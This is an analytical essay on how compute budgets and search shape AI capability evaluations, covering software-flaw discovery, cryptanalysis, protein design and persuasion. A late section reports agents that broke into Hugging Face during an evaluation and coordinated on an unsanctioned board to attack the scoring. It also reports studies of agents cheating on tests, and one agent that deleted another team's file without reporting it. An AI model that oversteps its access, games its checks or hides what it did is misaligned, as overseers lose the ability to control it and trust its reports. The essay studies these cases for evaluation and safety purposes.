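An evaluator can plot the share of runs that have succeeded by each token count, instead of choosing one token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a model's capability is this whole curve. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the longest task that a leading model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the limit rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

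Low token limits distort such horizons because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

A low token limit also makes progress look slower. Over the past year, the trend in AISI's horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, they would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one.

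The end of the curve shows whether the test stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate at the full budget with the rate at half of it, and convert the difference into percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 38% with 25 million tokens and 40% with 50 million is gaining 6.6 points per tenfold increase. They count anything below 1 point as a plateau. None of the ten models had plateaued on the narrow hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, so their scores on those tasks are lower limits.

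Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Suppose every run spends its whole budget, with these results:

| Budget per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.5% | $200 |
| $5 | 20% | $25 |
| $20 | 25% | $80 |

With a budget of $1 per run, the model usually runs out of money before it makes any progress. With $20, it spends most of the extra money on runs that went wrong early. An attacker using this model would do best to stop each unsuccessful run after $5 and start again. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on difficult tasks.

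Cost curves go out of date quickly, however. The Decoder reports that 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the openly available GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Token counts are more stable than prices, so it makes sense to report both.

### Extrapolating from rare successes

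An evaluator who can't run a million attempts may still be able to predict their results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for harmful answers, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For each of a modest number of prompts, the researchers estimate how likely the model is to produce the harmful answer. This probability can be far too small to show up in ordinary testing, but for a specific text they can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token.

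They then look at how the highest likelihood grows as they test more prompts. If p is the likelihood for the worst of n prompts, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly linearly with ln n. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a likelihood of about 1 in 9 million, and the worst of 10,000 has about 1 in 3,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 16 to 8, and it should halve again with the next hundredfold increase, so the worst of a million prompts would have a likelihood of about 1 in 55. Someone who had tested only 10,000 prompts, once each, would probably not have seen the behavior at all.

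Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. But the forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal is running a guided search, and may get a harmful answer much sooner than forecast.

The method also works better for short answers than for 15-hour attacks, where each attempt is expensive and there is no single text whose probability an evaluator could calculate. For long tasks, an evaluator can measure each stage separately. If a model gets through each of five stages 29% of the time, it will complete the whole task in about 0.2% of runs. Twenty runs of the whole task would probably all fail, but 20 runs of each stage should include about six successes per stage.

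Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed this method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024). *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) then tested it on tasks where the true success rate was known. The estimates were too low on many of them, since a model may solve a task without going through the stages its testers expected. A low estimate is still more useful than a record of nothing but failures.

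### What companies and the EU require

Company safety frameworks say in general terms that a test should match what an attacker could do. Testing under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to approximate the full capability that the relevant adversary could get from a model, using the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also calls for suitable harnesses.

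The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, for example by adjusting test-time compute, harnesses and tools. They also agree to provide enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. But none of these documents specifies a number of tries or a budget.

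An evaluator therefore has to decide which attacker to imitate, and this choice can determine the result. The model in the opening example is nearly harmless when used by an attacker with $400, but probably effective when used by one with $20,000. Even $20,000 is a small budget if the framework is about organised criminals or governments.

The wording of a threshold can also affect how much the number of tries matters. OpenAI puts a model in its "Critical" category for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI doesn't specify how often the model has to succeed, but it acted on an early version of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Under that standard, a few failed tries make little difference, because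 they rarely rule out that a model has the capability.

### Ord's argument about training compute

Under some rules, whether a model needs testing depends on how much computation went into training it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that test-time compute undermines such rules because they count only the computation used in training. A developer could train a model that stays just under the limit, and users could then make it as capable as a larger one by letting it compute for longer.

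In AISI's later results, raising the token limit twentyfold multiplied a leading model's horizon by seven, with no change to its training. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress.

Ord also distinguishes computation that users buy from computation that developers use during training to run long searches with a model and teach it to reproduce the results. A rule about training can cover this second kind if it defines training broadly enough. California's SB 53, for example, counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations.

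Defenders of training-compute thresholds never meant them to measure danger precisely. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes them as a first filter that picks out models for closer study and shouldn't alone determine what safeguards those models need. Regulators can also make exceptions. The AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

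A more direct reply is that test-time compute can't fully replace training. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the end, within a budget of 100 million tokens, and newer models generally gained more than older ones from the same increase in budget. This only partly supports the filter, because the newer models' advantage may come from better methods rather than more training compute. Ord's argument holds for models near the threshold, where a well-trained small model with a large budget could outperform a bigger one that the rule covers. It is weaker for models far below the threshold, which may not be able to make good use of the extra tokens.

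### Missing a danger or inventing one

An evaluator who spends too little on a test may miss a danger that an attacker with more money will find. Spending heavily may lead the evaluator to report a danger that exists only with a budget no attacker has, or only when an expert has built most of the solution into the harness.

Missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If it did 50 times as much harm, precautions would be worth taking whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeded about 2%. But the harm from false alarms is easy to ignore. They can keep a useful model from people who defend networks, and if they happen often enough, developers and governments will stop paying attention.

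A large budget is a poor reason to dismiss a result, since Greenblatt's point about falling prices applies to attackers too. But the amount still affects who could use the capability now. Almost any criminal group could afford a success that costs $1,000. Most could not afford one that costs $10 million, but it could already matter to a government, and testers can treat it as a reason to measure the price again in six months.

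An expert-built harness is harder to judge. If it took a team a year to build, most attackers couldn't build their own, but they could use this one if somebody published or stole it. As with the ARC harnesses, a tester can learn most by trying it on a second network that its builders never saw. If the model still gets in, it is dangerous in the hands of anyone who has the harness. Otherwise, the experts probably did the difficult part themselves.

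The simple harness in the Zero Energy test may have made the models look weaker than they are, while the absence of defenders and the extra access may have made them look stronger. Adding defenders who shut the model out after its first detected mistake would help show which effect is larger, but more runs wouldn't, because GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds every time.

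## Which dangers search can produce without general reasoning

A model attacking Zero Energy could check whether a step had worked by trying to use the access it should have gained. Few activities give such quick and reliable feedback. If danger requires reliable feedback, as ARC Prize thought AI reasoning did, we should expect abilities that depend on search only in fields with a fast, reliable checker, and we should worry much more about hacking than about dangers such as manipulation. We can test this by asking, for each field, what confirms a success, how long that takes and what AI has achieved there.

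### Flaws in software

Many security flaws are mistakes in how a program handles memory. They are easy to confirm because a tool called Address Sanitizer stops the program and reports the error when it happens. Anthropic's researchers reported 112 bugs of this kind, found by Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and all were real.

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described a search that relied on this check (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). They gave many copies of Anthropic's model a program and little more instruction than to find a vulnerability in it. Each copy started from a different file, and the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws were assigned first. A final copy discarded trivial reports.

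About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The worst flaw was 27 years old and would have let an outsider crash machines over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the average cost per flaw is a fairer measure. If "several dozen" means about 40, that average is about $500.

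A good checker can't explain this result by itself, because security researchers already had one. For years they had tested the video software FFmpeg by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Fuzzing is close to pure brute force. It had missed one flaw for 16 years, and so had every human reviewer. Mythos Preview found that flaw, and several hundred runs on FFmpeg, costing about $10,000, turned up several other important ones. (The 16-year-old flaw was not a critical one, and Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to make use of it.)

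A comparison of two models supports the same conclusion. Anthropic asked both to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Both models' attempts were checked the same way, so the improvement must have come from the generator. Carlini and colleagues say they didn't train Mythos Preview to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

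Search also has limits in computer security. In several thousand scans of Linux, the model found many flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better at attacks that start from an ordinary user's account on the same machine.

Flaws other than memory errors are harder to check. A logic flaw, such as a login page that lets in someone without a password, causes no crash because the program runs exactly as written. Mythos Preview reported many such flaws, but Carlini and colleagues could not confirm them with the near-perfect reliability they had for memory errors. No tool measures how serious a flaw is, either. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but Help Net Security describes a set of 27 findings in which the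 model overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one.

### Can small models do the same?

The security company AISLE replied that much of this didn't need a leading model. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap, openly available models recovered much of the same analysis when shown the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and concludes that the advantage lies in the system around the model. Fort compares broad scanning with cheap models to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

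But AISLE had shown the models only the relevant piece of code. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that the models recognised the flaw 18 times out of 18, but also raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 cases with no flaw. If one file in 1,000 contains a flaw, that rate would produce about 666 false alarms for every real discovery. Searching with many adequate models is therefore useful only if something else can quickly dismiss their false alarms.

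The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* describes a closer comparison by the security company Semgrep, which pointed several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, at the files containing two of the flaws without giving further hints. By the post's account, the models failed to find the flaws. AISLE then built a simple harness that scans a whole codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that this harness repeatedly found one of the two flaws, in the operating system FreeBSD, with a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The post's author replied that this flaw was much simpler than the other one, in OpenBSD, which AISLE had not rediscovered.

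A well-designed search lets a weak model find some of what a strong one finds, though the strong model can do more. What the weak model can find matters more for judging danger than the dispute suggests, because anybody can download such a model. Anthropic's lead over other companies was also short. Five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that AISI had found a generally available model comparable to Anthropic's.

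Defenders can run the same searches, but they still have to fix the flaws they find, and an attacker needs only one that remains unfixed. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their report, people had repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

### Cryptography

Some cryptographic attacks are as easy to check as a crash. A tester picks a secret key at random, runs the attack and sees if it recovers the key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes such an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that is a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. A group of Mythos Preview agents needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. One agent rejected the central idea as infeasible before a second worked out how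 to use it.

Another attack, on the widely used cipher AES, was much harder to check. Mythos Preview took a week to find it, and two researchers who weren't cryptographers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The attack applies to a weakened version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but it still needs about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can run it.

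The slow check didn't prevent the discovery. The model could test parts of its argument by calculation, and it proposed and rejected several ideas before it found the important one. Its expectations were a bigger obstacle at first. It didn't seriously attempt the cipher because so many experts had studied it, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new.

Anthropic's lattice results, published on 30 November 2026, involved one question with a near-perfect checker and another with no checker. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. According to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), an internal Claude model discovered the results, and AI models wrote the machine-checked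 proofs.

The main result is a quantum algorithm whose cost grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than anyone had expected. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers gives the growth for a fixed number of components as

n^O(log n)

where n is the size of each component. To get a feel for this, take n^(log₂ n) and ignore all constants. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the cost from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas a cost of 2^n would rise from 2^256 to 2^512.

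In practice, the constants are enormous. The panel estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still much too slow to be practical. The standards reach higher security levels by adding components while keeping n at 256, so the slower growth in n doesn't directly help an attacker.

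A proof checker can establish that the theorem is true, but people still had to work out whether it was dangerous. The panel expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will make real systems easier to break. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the standards over the long run.

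The panel also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on lattice systems without the special structure, and none that ordinary computers could run against mainstream lattice systems. These failures are more reassuring if the search was large, since a week of failure by 10,000 agents would be much better evidence of security than an afternoon of failure by one.

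### Proteins

In biology, the final check is a laboratory experiment, which can take days or weeks. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could nevertheless design small proteins that attach to a chosen target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. It also describes a second experiment with a less demanding task, designing new sequences for the binding parts of small antibodies, in which 128 of 182 designs worked.

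A slow check matters less when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. If each design had a 10.9% chance of binding, testing 20 would give a 90% chance that at least one binds. A single round of tests may therefore be enough, and the model doesn't need feedback on each design before proposing the next. In the first experiment, specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test, so fast but imperfect checks came before the slow, reliable one.

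Protein design offers the clearest evidence that generality isn't necessary. RFdiffusion, a model that generates protein structures and can do little else, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, and nobody would credit it with general reasoning. The comparison is loose because the two experiments were separate.

A protein that binds its target is also still far from being a medicine or a weapon. Testing whether it does what somebody wants inside a living body takes much longer, and no one can do that for hundreds of candidates in one batch. The laboratory results show that search can work with a slow checker, but not that it can complete a project in which every stage needs one.

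### Persuasion and freelance work

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Someone trying to persuade a stranger can see the replies, but can't see whether the stranger's opinion has changed or restart the conversation to try a better argument. This suggests that AI ability isn't limited to tasks where results can be checked quickly.

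Paid freelance work also lacks an instant checker, since the client decides at the end whether the result is good enough. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

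These results refute the broad claim that AI is only good at what it can quickly check. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about search, because a model was trained on an enormous amount of human argument and may persuade people by imitating arguments that have worked.

The check may also have happened earlier, during training. A developer could survey people before and after thousands of conversations, train a model on the ones that changed minds, and end up with a persuader that needs no further feedback. The chess network that learned from Stockfish's searches is a similar case. In freelance projects, an agent can quickly check parts of its work, such as whether its code runs or its video plays, even if it can't quickly check the whole. One could test how much this matters by sorting the projects by how much of each a computer could check, then comparing success rates.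 If nearly all of Fable's successes were in the checkable group, the narrower claim would still be defensible.

Even if search works only where answers can be checked quickly, that would not be very reassuring about other fields. A persuasive system is dangerous in the hands of a fraudster even if it learned persuasion by imitation rather than search. And if systems can also be trained on the results of slow checks, a field without fast checks is protected only until someone pays for slow ones.

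### Solutions nobody wanted

A large enough search tends to find any way of passing a check without doing the job. This happened outside the laboratory in July 2026.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing answer keys, although news reports such as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describe the agents as looking for the answers.

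On either account, the checker had become a target. Nobody had asked for the attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) places it among several recent incidents in which systems had been told only to complete an evaluation.

The risk grows with the number of agents. If an agent working alone has a one in 500 chance of trying something forbidden, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents does so is 91%. But these agents weren't independent, and experiments suggest that bad ideas spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid tested 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Some agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated to pass an automatic test. When it showed a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat only partly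 solved the problem, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down.

Vaid's experiments tested cheating on tasks, not break-ins, so they don't explain what happened in July. They do show why adding up each agent's risk can badly underestimate the risk from a team. A message board that spreads useful partial results, as in OpenAI's mathematical work, will spread a forbidden shortcut just as well.

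The break-in depended on fairly general capabilities as well as search. A score to maximise gave the agents at Hugging Face a reason to attack, but they could do it only because they were able to act on the outside world, coordinate and cope with surroundings their developers hadn't meant them to reach. Greenblatt's script would not have attacked anyone even if it had run 8 million programs instead of 8,000.

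Cheating is also common in tests with much lower stakes. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

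| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models and cheated least, so being good at search doesn't make cheating unavoidable. Training evidently makes a large difference. But even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, a company that runs such tasks 1,000 times should expect about eight instances of cheating. Low rates on ordinary tasks also may not carry over to other settings. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

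Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on hacking challenges and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but counting only honest solutions lowered it to 26.1%. Some of the apparent hacking skill in tests is therefore skill at finding published answers, which is a different danger from the one the tests were meant to measure. The strictest warning cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

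### Does the checker or the model predict danger better?

The fields differ enormously in how quickly anyone can confirm a success:

| Field | What confirms success | Speed | What AI achieved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flaws | Crash detector | Seconds | Dozens of flaws in OpenBSD for under $20,000 |
| HAWK signatures | Running the attack | Quick enough to run in full | Smallest version 67 million times easier to break |
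| Weakened AES | People checking the argument | Nearly a month | Attack 200 to 800 times faster |
| Protein binding | Laboratory test | Days or weeks, in large batches | 10.9% of designs bound |
| Persuasion | Donations or surveys | After the conversation | Better than debate champions |
| Freelance projects | Human judges | After delivery | 41.3% as good as a professional's |

The results did not arrive in roughly this order, though they should have if checkers alone determined where danger appeared. The persuasion study came out in June, two months after Anthropic's report on software flaws and a month before the one on HAWK.

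An ability seems more likely to become cheap and dependable enough for people to use at scale when there is a good way to check its results. In software, Anthropic concentrated on memory flaws partly because they were easier to confirm than logic flaws. The most serious unplanned incident also involved hacking, where agents can tell immediately whether they have broken in.

The model's general ability is a better guide to when a danger will appear. Crash detectors are much older than Mythos Preview, and fuzzers had been searching with them for years. The generator changed in 2026, which Anthropic attributes to broad improvements rather than special training in hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's unbroken run of successes on Zero Energy came only months after a model first beat a much easier range.

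This evidence is biased, because abilities are also easier to notice where success is easy to confirm. An evaluator can count crashes but would struggle to count the people a chatbot had talked into a bad decision. Some of the apparent link between good checkers and danger may only reflect where people have been able to measure danger.

These results give limited support to JWS's argument that only a general system could cause a catastrophe. None of them shows an AI carrying out a long plan against people who keep changing their defences. But RFdiffusion and AISLE's small models show that narrow or weak systems can supply parts of a dangerous project when a checker is available. A new checker can therefore change the risk even if the model proposing the designs doesn't improve. For example, if someone built a program that predicted laboratory results almost perfectly, a search that now waits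 weeks for each batch of proteins could test millions of designs overnight.
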